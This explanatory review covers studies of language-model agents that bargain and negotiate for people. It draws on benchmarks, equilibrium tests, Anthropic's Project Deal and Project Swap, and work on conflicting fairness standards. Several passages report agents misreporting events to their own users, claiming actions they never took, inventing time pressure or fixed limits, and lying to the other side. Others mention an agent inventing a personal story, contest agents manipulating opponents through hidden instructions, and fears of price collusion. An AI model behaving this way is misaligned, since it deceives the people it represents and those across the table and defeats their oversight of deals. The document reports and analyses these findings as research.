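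A model's score against this simulation may not predict how it would do against a person. But the ranking changed little when the researchers replaced the invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the old and new scores of the 11 models they retested. The penalty for reading informative messages shrank for all 11, probably because a known market price gave them a more reliable reference.

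### A test against equilibrium

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models negotiate with each other and compared the results with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which extends subgame-perfect equilibrium to games with hidden information. In this equilibrium, each party's plan is its best choice at every point, given its beliefs about the other side's private information. Each party also updates those beliefs by the laws of probability whenever the other side makes a move that the equilibrium allows for.

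In their game, a manufacturer sells to a shop. Each unit costs the manufacturer 30 to make, and the shop can resell it for 60. They negotiate the quantity and the total payment. Only the shop knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, and the manufacturer considers both equally likely. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree.

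Each unsold unit or missed sale costs 30, so the most profitable order equals average demand. If demand is normally distributed, with the standard deviation of 10 that Liang and Xu chose, the surplus is about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low. A buyer with high demand is therefore tempted to claim that demand is low in order to pay less.

In equilibrium, talks end quickly, after 1.25 rounds on average. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts the offer, while a low-demand buyer refuses it and makes a counteroffer in the second round. If the buyer moves first, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts at once. Liang and Xu took the equilibrium for seller-first talks from Feng and colleagues (2015) but had to derive the buyer-first version themselves.

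They tested three models from each of three companies:

- *Flagship*: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.
- *Mid-tier*: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B.
- *Baseline*: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

The oldest model came out in mid-2024 and the newest in late 2025, so even the flagships are most of a year old. Of the project's 9,840 negotiations, 2,160 were in the main experiment, which had the same model play both sides and gave these results.

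| | Deals | Rounds | Surplus before delay costs | Surplus after delay costs | Contracts that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

The baseline models closed nearly every deal, but almost one contract in five left a party worse off than no deal would have, even though the prompts told both agents to refuse such contracts. This is the most serious fault, and deal rate again doesn't measure it. A firm that uses a weak model can catch these contracts with a simple program that calculates the profit before anyone signs.

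The better models usually found the right quantity but took more rounds to do it. Liang and Xu interpret the extra rounds as a search, in which capable models propose, get refused and adjust. That works well when delay has no penalty, but in this game delay reduced the value of a deal. The agents' prompts gave a discount factor for each side, ranging from 0.9 down to 0.4, so the least patient parties lost 60% of a deal's value after one round of delay.

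The agents hurried somewhat, taking 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4, but that was still about twice as long as in equilibrium. A real firm wouldn't lose a third of its surplus this way, since two programs can exchange several offers in under a minute. Liang and Xu therefore describe the discounted figures as a stress test. They show more about how well the agents act on a stated cost of delay than about what automation would cost a firm.

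The split of the surplus depended mainly on patience, as in Rubinstein's model. The announced discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. But the company that made the model also mattered. When a model played both sides, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The equilibrium depends only on the rules and payoffs, so it cannot explain why Qwen sellers gave away more than OpenAI sellers in the same game. When Qwen3-Max played itself, the two sides together obtained 98.7% of the available surplus, but when it sold to other companies' flagship models, it kept only 27%.

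Limiting GPT-5-mini to numerical offers also raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3%. Nothing that affected either side's profit had changed, so the earlier difference must have come from what the agents said to each other.

Liang and Xu point out that a principal can choose how patient its agent acts. A firm that badly needs parts by Friday could tell its agent that delay hardly matters. In their experiments, the best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling, but each agent accepted the other's announced discount factor as true. If every firm could announce any number it liked, sellers would have little reason to believe a buyer who claimed to be in no hurry.

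### Comparisons with people

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier study. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000, the seller would take no less than $225,000, and neither knew the other's limit. People opened near the midpoint and settled at a median price of $230,000.

The researchers had four small OpenAI models, released between July 2024 and April 2025, each negotiate 100 times against a copy of itself. All four opened at $225,000 as the buyer. When the agents could converse freely, the median price was $225,000 for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Results were similar when they could exchange only numbers.

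A buyer who gets the house for $225,000 captures the entire $10,000 surplus, so it is hard to agree with Shah and colleagues that the low openings show buyers failing to assert themselves or to work out how much room they had. It was the sellers who bargained badly, and some revealed their limit early despite instructions to keep it private. The buyers may also have opened low because they were following instructions. The prompts that Shah and colleagues print for a later part of the study give the buyer a "target price" of $225,000, which is also the seller's limit, and the main experiment may have used the same target.

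In that later part, the prompts described one side as strong or weak. A strong seller, for example, had other interested buyers and no need to hurry. The models mostly did not respond to this. Given details about the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000, whether the seller or the buyer was strong. Time pressure should weaken a bargainer, so failing to respond to it looks like a mistake. It is less clear that the other interested buyers should have mattered, because the strong seller's limit was still $225,000 and an outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than the party would get anyway.

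TERMS-Bench and Liang and Xu's experiments both suggest that better models bargain better. Shah and colleagues conclude that they do not, but their evidence is weak because they tested only four small models from one company, which cover a much narrower range of ability.

When a negotiation covers several issues, meeting in the middle on each can waste gains, as it did with the desk's delivery date. Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether models make this mistake. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent's values were the reverse. They gain 400 together if each takes all of the good it prefers, but only 300, or 75% of that, if they split both goods evenly.

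In free conversation, agents built on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout (a model from April 2025) achieved 75.3% and 76.1% of the possible total when they reached a deal, almost exactly what an even split would give. A fixed format for offers raised Llama 4 Scout's result to 83.5% but hardly helped Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are old and fairly weak, and each condition had only 30 negotiations. Leading models would probably do better on a trade this simple.

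### Do friendly agents do better?

The researchers in these studies wrote the prompts themselves, but *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT that let outsiders write them. Each of the 253 entrants, who came from more than 50 countries, wrote a prompt for an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents then met each other in about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The judges scored how much each agent gained, how much both sides gained together, how satisfied the opponent was and how quickly the two sides agreed.

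The study's final version appeared in *PNAS* in 2026, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Liang and Xu report that it covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

In the first version, Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents closed more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more points overall. In the deals they closed, however, they claimed less than colder agents. Dominant agents claimed more when they closed a deal, but the two sides together gained less.

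These findings are consistent. Suppose $40 is at stake in every negotiation. A warm agent that closes 90% of its deals and gains $18 from each averages $16.20 per negotiation, while a cold agent that closes 60% and gains $24 from each averages $14.40. The abstract of a later version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* reports that warmth was associated with better results on all the main measures. This is compatible with warm agents getting slightly worse terms in each deal, as long as they close enough extra deals to compensate.

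One prompt instructed its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, but the agent struggled to gain much because opponents often walked away. Another, "Therapist 2.0", instructed its agent to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal, and the agent did well at both. The overall winner had its agent write out its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should leave before each negotiation. Some agents also manipulated their opponents through hidden instructions.

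The competition does not prove that warmth caused the better results. People who wrote friendly prompts may also have written more careful ones, and the main analysis accounted only for warmth and dominance. The choice of model matters even more, because warmth helped mainly by preventing failed talks, and GPT-4o-mini fails often. In TERMS-Bench it closed just over half of the possible deals, while every newer model closed at least 95%. When nearly all talks succeed anyway, a friendly agent may still concede too much but lose most of the benefit of warmth.

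### Can feedback or training help?

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models that act as buyers. They first built a score, MERIT, from three quantities: the buyer's share of the surplus, how far the buyer brought down the asking price, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. They chose the weights to fit the judgments of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations.

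They then put the score into the buyer's prompt. A buyer might now guess that a camera cost the seller $400 and calculate what a price of $450 would be worth, instead of planning to "feign disinterest". In single-product sales against a seller run by DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised the average score of six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1.58 to 1.75. The deal rate rose only from 96.4% to 96.6%, so the buyers must have got better terms or products closer to what they wanted.

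They also trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, on negotiations that people had preferred. Its score for single-product sales barely changed, at 1.33. For sales with several products, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65% to 93%. Failed negotiations appear to count as roughly zero, since a rigid strategy that closed 5% of its deals scored about 0.1. If so, the score per closed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57, and most of the improvement came from reaching more agreements. The trained model's skill carried over to a seller and market conditions that were not in its training data.

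The score favours agreement. For example, a buyer might be willing to pay up to $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400 and has an asking price of $550. Buying it for $450 scores 2.20. Buying it for $500 leaves the buyer no better off than walking away, but still scores 1.40 because the buyer got the right product for less than the asking price. The prompted buyers also had an advantage because Oh and colleagues judged them mainly by the same score the buyers were following.

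MERIT measures only the buyer's side, and when only price is at stake, equally trained sellers could take back much of the gain. Training that helped both sides find better trades would be more valuable, but a score for buyers alone can't show whether training does this. Albayaydh and Zhao mention other recent work that trains models to trade when values are hidden. That work found that models can calculate an offer's value more easily when the binding offer is separate from the conversation.

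### Reasoning, imitation or a habit of agreeing

Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that language models may concede early and split things evenly because their makers train them to be agreeable. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer pleasant ones, and a model trained to please its user may behave the same way toward its opponent. This explanation fits the sellers that sold the house at their lowest price and the models that did worse when TERMS-Bench's opponent sent informative messages.

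In TERMS-Bench, models almost never made a deal when no good deal existed, which is evidence against a simple habit of agreeing. Even GPT-4o-mini always refused. However, Liang and Xu's baseline models, which include GPT-4o-mini, accepted many contracts at a loss. This may be because an agent can reject a bad price by comparing two numbers, but to reject a bad supply contract it has to estimate how many units the shop will sell. The flagship models also took longer to agree than the weaker ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were eager to please.

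Imitation of people explains some of the results. Vaccaro and colleagues were struck by how closely the effects of warmth and dominance matched decades of research on human negotiators, and models could easily have learned such patterns from human writing. But the models that bargained over the house did not settle on a price in the middle, which is the most consistent human result. Human behaviour in general also doesn't easily explain the large differences between companies' models, since they all learned from a great deal of human writing.

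There is also good evidence of some reasoning. Agents sped up when delay cost more, found nearly all of the surplus in a fairly complicated contract, and bargained hard once they knew an opponent's limit. In TERMS-Bench, the leading models were bad at working out that limit from the opponent's moves and at acting sensibly while still unsure of it. This is a serious weakness because hidden limits are what make bargaining difficult in theory.

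A correct answer doesn't always show that a model reasoned its way there. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. The bidder with the highest value was told the item was worth 90 to it. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, although the bidder with the highest value won every time. Llama 4 Scout may have understood the rule, remembered it from a textbook or just repeated the number in its prompt. An auction in which winners pay their own bids would help separate these explanations, because a winning bid of 90 would earn nothing, so a bidder that understood the rule would bid less.

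## What happens when people let an AI agent negotiate for them?

In most tests of bargaining models, researchers tell the agent what each outcome is worth, but a real principal has no list of these values to give it. The person buying the desk may never have thought about what early delivery is worth until a seller offers it.

A delegate has to learn its principal's trade-offs from little information, act on them against an opponent, and judge when to stop and ask. Economists often study delegation as a conflict of interest, where the agent and the principal want different things. An AI delegate can fail even without such a conflict because it doesn't know enough.

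### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the seller offers to deliver the desk this week for an extra $12. The buyer's agent thinks that early delivery is equally likely to be worth $30 to the buyer or nothing. Accepting would leave the buyer either $18 better off or $12 worse off, an average gain of $3, so an agent that can't ask the buyer should accept. If the agent asks first, it can accept if the buyer values early delivery and decline otherwise, which raises the average gain to $9. Asking therefore adds $6 on average, so the agent should ask unless the buyer would give up more than $6 to avoid the interruption.

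An agent that was already 90% sure the buyer wanted early delivery would gain $15 on average by accepting and $16.20 by asking, so asking would add only $1.20. A good interview at the start can therefore reduce interruptions later. But the agent also has to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. The leading models in TERMS-Bench handled uncertainty about their opponents badly, and they may have the same problem with their own principals.

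### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which people let AI agents buy and sell real goods for them. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the prompt for that person's Claude agent, which had $100 to spend.

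For a week the agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, a workplace messaging platform. The people they represented could not step in or approve a deal. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way outside an experiment.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its participants later met to swap their goods. Participants learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after taking a survey. In the real market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

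Because chance decided who got which model, the mixed markets show how much the model contributed.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
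| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | No |

Together, the two price effects imply that an item would sell for about $5.13 more if the seller had Opus and the buyer had Haiku than if they swapped models. That difference is about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. In one extreme case, the same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

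The price effects are less certain than the number of deals because the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the $2.68 came from that search rather than from haggling, though the principal gets the same money either way.

### Did people notice?

Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, so both groups thought their deals were fair. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

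Fairness ratings are a weak test of this, though. A seller who would take $60 for the desk gains from a price of $75, and has little reason to call it unfair even if a better agent might have got $80. A more direct test is how participants ranked their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey can't rule out that people noticed somewhat.

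They also had the unusual advantage of being able to compare four versions of the same week. Someone who delegates a salary negotiation sees only one outcome and never learns what a stronger agent would have got.

### How much do instructions matter?

Participants could tell their agents how to bargain. One asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent did so throughout. Another wanted low opening offers and hard bargaining. Sellers who asked their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on what sellers received. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay significantly less either.

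Participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between models. People who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways, such as owning better things. An asking price is also an instruction, and it may matter more than a request to be tough.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. Anthropic acknowledges that this is somewhat in tension with its own result from Project Deal. If they are right, giving everyone the same model doesn't give everyone the same bargaining power, because differences between people carry over into what they tell their agents. Entrants' prompts also made a clear difference in the MIT competition. Project Deal's result may have differed because Claude's interviews gave everyone's instructions a similar form, which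 left less room for skill at writing prompts.

The participants also had little reason to bargain hard. They were volunteers from an AI company, selling cheap items to colleagues and spending money the company had given them. One told the interviewer that he wanted his coworkers to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Instructions might matter more, or do more damage, among strangers with more at stake.

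Some agents made mistakes that a short conversation with their principal would have prevented. One bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Another, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented a story about having just moved home. That did no harm, but an agent that invents details while selling a used car could get its principal into serious trouble.

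### Learning a person's taste in five minutes

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees at six offices (201 people, according to the French technology site Clubic) each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check whether that person's agent would have ranked them the same way.

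On average, the agent and its principal ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had tossed a coin. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the chat improved the agent's score by only about five pairs, though Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short chat. The agents traded well with what they knew, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what they didn't know about their principals.

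Anthropic also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic, half of the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone got a book. These cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Ruthless agents still scored only 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku.

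This agrees with Project Deal, although the same company ran both experiments with its own staff. The scores came from Claude's ranking of the books rather than the readers' own, so they measure how well an agent got what it believed its principal wanted. If the readers had scored the results themselves, the stronger model's advantage would probably have been smaller, since a skilled negotiator may pursue the wrong book.

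### Adviser, coach or delegate

People can also keep the decision and use AI only for advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips had a different, private value for each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to trade. The chips' values were plain numbers, so there were no personal tastes for the AI to discover.

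Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the AI suggested a move and the player decided. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself. Players chose on each turn whether to use the help.

More participants preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but the groups' total surplus rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a "human filter": the AI's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own in every condition, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored them and went back to the trades people make without help.

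The players didn't necessarily choose badly. The delegate clearly raised the group's total, but the evidence that it helped the person using it was only suggestive. Some of the benefit went to players who weren't using AI, whose surplus rose by 21.6% because delegates proposed better swaps that they could accept. A player who cared only about their own chips therefore had less reason to hand over control than you would expect from the group's gain.

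The result also depends on the AI knowing exactly what each chip was worth. In Project Swap, the agent disagreed with its principal on 39% of book pairs, so a reader who overrode the agent's choice would often have been right. Zhu and colleagues propose a middle course in which the delegate acts by itself but the user has a limited time to veto the move.

### When the principal stays involved

A veto or a mid-game question creates new problems because it adds a conversation between the agent and its principal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran eight models through seven negotiation games, with and without a user on one side. The agent's prompt included the preferences when there was no user; otherwise, the agent had to ask the user about them in a private channel and get the user's consent before a deal became final. A language model,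 GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 35.8% in a simple sale and 25.9% in a game of splitting $100, but it was not significant in the two games where the parties could trade several kinds of goods. The conversations therefore seem to have helped agents more to claim a larger share than to find better trades. If both sides had users, much of the gain might cancel out.

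The gain depended on the content of the conversation. It fell by about half, to 7.0%, when the user took part only in the opening consultation. There was no gain when the user replied to everything with a passive message such as "I'll leave it to you".

Agents with a user bargained harder than agents without one, making 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9 and conceding less each time. They were also more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed limit, which happened in 17.4% of negotiations with a user and 2.9% without one. One user had described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". This resembles the commitments that Schelling described, except that the user had made no commitment. Presenting preferences as fixed limits had almost no relation to how much the agent earned.

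More worryingly, in 14.3% of negotiations, agents misreported events to their own users, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or put false time pressure on them. One agent pressed its user to accept an offer by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, which the seller had never said. Another told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". False claims and other misconduct towards the other side also rose, from 2.6% of negotiations to 5.5%. The agents did not earn more by doing any of this.

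Rates of misbehaviour towards the user differed greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in half of its negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16.3% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Pan and colleagues used another GPT-5.6 model to judge the transcripts, and it may have rated similar models more leniently. Real people might also check an agent's claims more or less carefully than the simulated users did.

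These results suggest that requiring the principal's approval at the end may not be enough of a safeguard when the agent bargains freely. If the agent says that $90 is the seller's final offer when it isn't, the buyer may approve a bad deal. A safer system would show the buyer the seller's messages beside the agent's summary.

### Who is bound by the deal?

Approval also has a legal purpose, because it shows that the principal agreed to the terms. Suppose a buyer tells an agent to spend no more than $100 on the desk, and the agent agrees to pay $130 without the buyer's approval. Can the seller hold the buyer to that price?

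In Project Deal, everyone knew beforehand that they would exchange whatever their agents agreed to, but strangers have no such understanding. Anthropic slightly overstated the problem when it wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, has produced a Model Law on Automated Contracting, though a model law is only a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it.

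Older laws about acting on someone else's behalf are hard to apply to AI agents. Clubic points to the French law of mandates, which has been in the Civil Code since 1804. Under a mandate, one person authorizes another to act in their name, and the second person may not exceed that authority. An AI agent isn't a person, so it is unclear how far these rules can apply to it.

A court could instead treat the agent as a tool and its messages as the buyer's own. The buyer would then owe $130 and would have to pay for every mistake, perhaps even one the seller caused by hiding instructions in a message. The opposite rule would let a buyer cancel any deal that breaks the buyer's private instructions to the agent. That would be unfair to sellers, because buyers could keep the good deals and cancel the bad ones, and a seller could never be sure a sale was final. A compromise would bind the buyer to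 any deal within limits that the seller had a chance to check.

Signed mandates could make it possible to check those limits. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet that relayed the report, one option is to give each agent a digitally signed document that verifies its user's instructions and goals and the rules it must follow. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic studia le regole per gli agenti AI che negoziano per te* adds that agents could use these documents to check each other's authority. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment on it.

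The buyer's limit would have to stay sealed while the agents bargain. Once they settled on $80, the document could confirm only that the buyer's agent may pay that much. The signature would prove only that the buyer had authorised the deal, and the seller's agent could still have lied about the desk.

### Unequal agents

Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition and is now at Harvard Business School, hopes that AI agents will help people who could never afford a professional negotiator. But according to Clubic, she warns that the best agents could widen existing inequalities in bargaining power if wealthier people get them first. Some companies already charge for stronger agents. OpenAI, for example, offers its "dots", personal agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model, only to subscribers to the Pro and Business Premium versions of ChatGPT.

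In Project Deal, a higher price for an Opus seller was a loss for the buyer. This suggests that if everyone upgraded to Opus, the price advantages would cancel out, but everyone would still have to pay for the upgrade. Anyone who didn't upgrade while others did would be even worse off. The upgrade isn't entirely wasteful, because Opus users also completed about two more deals each, and those extra deals presumably benefited both sides.

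Competition between AI companies might not correct bad bargaining by their agents. Customers have little reason to switch to a better agent if they can't tell from their results that their current one bargains badly. Published tests in which agents negotiate over identical goods would help customers compare them.

### What does an agent owe the other side?

The natural starting point is that an agent should be loyal to its principal, the person it negotiates for. Someone who asks an agent to buy a desk expects it to seek a low price. If the agent pays the seller an extra $10 out of kindness, it spends the buyer's money without permission. And if both sides have equally good agents, each side already has an agent to defend its interests.

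In practice, one agent may negotiate better than the other, and one company may supply both. In Project Deal, Claude represented every buyer and every seller. One participant let her agent spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were "finding their way to a fellow Claude". Nobody minded this in a $3 sale, but someone selling a house would not want their agent to be influenced by which model the buyer was using.

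Even perfectly loyal agents can harm people outside the deal, as the two furniture shops did when they agreed on a minimum price. Clubic reports that several companies told France's competition authority they feared such collusion if agents began negotiating prices with each other.

According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic is looking at how lawyers represent their clients while still respecting fair outcomes, and is developing "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have opposing interests. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how an agent can judge whether another AI is reliable without becoming more and more suspicious.

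Lawyers' practice suggests a norm that would forbid agents to lie to the other side but let the principal decide how generous to be. An agent could open at $65 for the desk and refuse to reveal its limit, but it could not claim that $65 was the limit or invent a rival seller. The evidence so far suggests that this norm would cost principals little on average, since Pan and colleagues found no gain from misconduct. However, the false claims by the agents they studied were often just errors. A deliberate lie about a reservation value can be very profitable, as it would have been for the buyer who reported a false ceiling to Cognizant's arbiter.

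An agent with a duty to seek a fair outcome would have to do more than be honest. The seller's agent might have to turn down $99 offered by a buyer's weak agent, even though the buyer would still gain $1. The seller may reasonably object, and the agent would need a rule for deciding which price is fair. The cooperative agents in the book exchange had a simple goal, a book for everyone, but two agents that both sought a fair price for the desk could still disagree about what it was.

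## What if two AI agents follow different standards of fairness?

Ana and Ben each send an agent to divide the 100 hours on the laser cutter, and each agent will demand only its principal's fair share by its own standard. Ana's agent uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain. Ben's agent uses the egalitarian solution, which gives both the same gain. Ana's agent demands 55.6 units of utility, which would take 55.6 hours. Ben's agent demands 33.3 units, which would take 66.7 hours. The demands add up to 122.2 hours, so if neither agent gives way, there is no deal and both principals get nothing.

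Each agent asks for a fair share by its own standard, and either rule would have led to a deal if both had used it. Swapping the rules causes a smaller problem. Ana's agent then asks for 33.3 hours and Ben's for 44.4, which leaves the machine idle for 22.2 hours that both could use.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Julian Stastny and colleagues (2021) use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where agents follow different standards of fairness. They describe each standard as a *welfare function*, a formula that scores outcomes for the group, such as the sum or the product of the agents' gains.

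### When the standards diverge

Stastny and colleagues use a game to illustrate the problem. Two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and they get nothing if they choose differently. In a symmetric version, two Bach tickets are worth 3 to the first player and 2 to the second, while two Stravinsky tickets are worth 2 to the first and 3 to the second. If they choose the concert by a coin toss that both can see, each gets 2.5 on average. Every impartial welfare function (one that ignores which player is which) recommends the coin toss, so players who use different impartial functions still agree on what to do.

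In the asymmetric version, Bach is worth 4 and 1, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Now the welfare functions give different advice.

| Standard | Recommended choice | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Largest product (Nash) | Coin toss | 3, 1.5 |

Some outcomes have no such defence. Between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard would favour the second pair, because swapping the players in the first gives (10, 15), which is better for both. Impartiality can therefore rule out some selfish claims, but an agent can often still choose an impartial standard that favours its own side. In the laser cutter example, the rules that bargaining theorists have proposed give Ana anything from 20 to 100 hours, so an agent that wanted more for her could usually cite a respectable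 principle.

### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues imagined companies that train their agents separately and then release them to deal with each other. They tested this scenario with four repeated games. Two, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins on a grid, and each can hurt the other by taking coins of the other's colour.

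The other two games, the asymmetric concert game and a variant of the Coin Game, allow several kinds of cooperation. In the Coin Game variant, the agents can collect some coins only together. Always collecting these coins gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more. A standard that accounts for inequality would let the other agent sometimes take a different coin for itself.

The researchers used two training methods. Under LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns, but receives no welfare function. Under amTFT, a version of tit-for-tat, the agent learns a punishment plan and a cooperative plan that maximises a chosen welfare function. It switches to punishment when it detects cheating. Some amTFT agents maximised the total payoff, while others used a function that penalised inequality.

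The scoring gave full marks to any outcome that was best under at least one of the welfare functions, so that it wouldn't favour one standard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when paired. In the two asymmetric games, separately trained agents that shared a welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse.

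The LOLA results show that normative disagreement can arise by accident. In the concert game, different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. A developer who never thought about it could release an agent that in effect follows a standard of fairness.

The amTFT agents failed differently in the two asymmetric games. In the concert game, they kept choosing different concerts because they did not treat the mismatch as cheating and had no other way to respond to it. In the Coin Game variant, they mistook some of the other agent's attempts at fairness for cheating and punished them.

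### The price of being flexible

Stastny and colleagues then gave the amTFT agents a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When such an agent detects that its opponent is following a different welfare function, it picks again at random from its list. It punishes the opponent only after ruling out this kind of disagreement. Cooperation increased significantly even when only one agent was adaptable, and coordination failed only when the agents' lists did not overlap.

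However, a flexible agent is easy to exploit. In the concert game, an agent that accepts either standard ends up following the only one that a stubborn opponent accepts. The table shows the average payoffs once the agents have settled on a concert, assuming that flexible agents choose between the standards with equal odds.

| | Player 2's agent accepts only Stravinsky | Player 2's agent accepts either |
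|---|---|---|
| Player 1's agent accepts only Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1's agent accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each developer wants its agent to be stubborn if the other agent is flexible, and flexible if the other is stubborn. So choosing how flexible to make an agent is another bargaining problem, and it can fail in the same way. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability, which they consider the most fundamental limit on their method.

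One compromise is to let an agent accept both standards but choose its preferred one more often. This protects the agent, but it slows agreement when both agents do it. If each chooses its preferred standard nine times out of ten, they match in only 18% of rounds, compared with 50% if they choose with equal odds.

The agents were small and used simple strategies. The experiment also made adaptation easier than it would be in practice, because the agents had a correct model of each other's payoffs and the researchers wrote the short list of standards in advance. If Ana's agent didn't know how much an hour was worth to Ben, it couldn't tell whether a demand for 66.7 hours came from an egalitarian agent or a greedy one.

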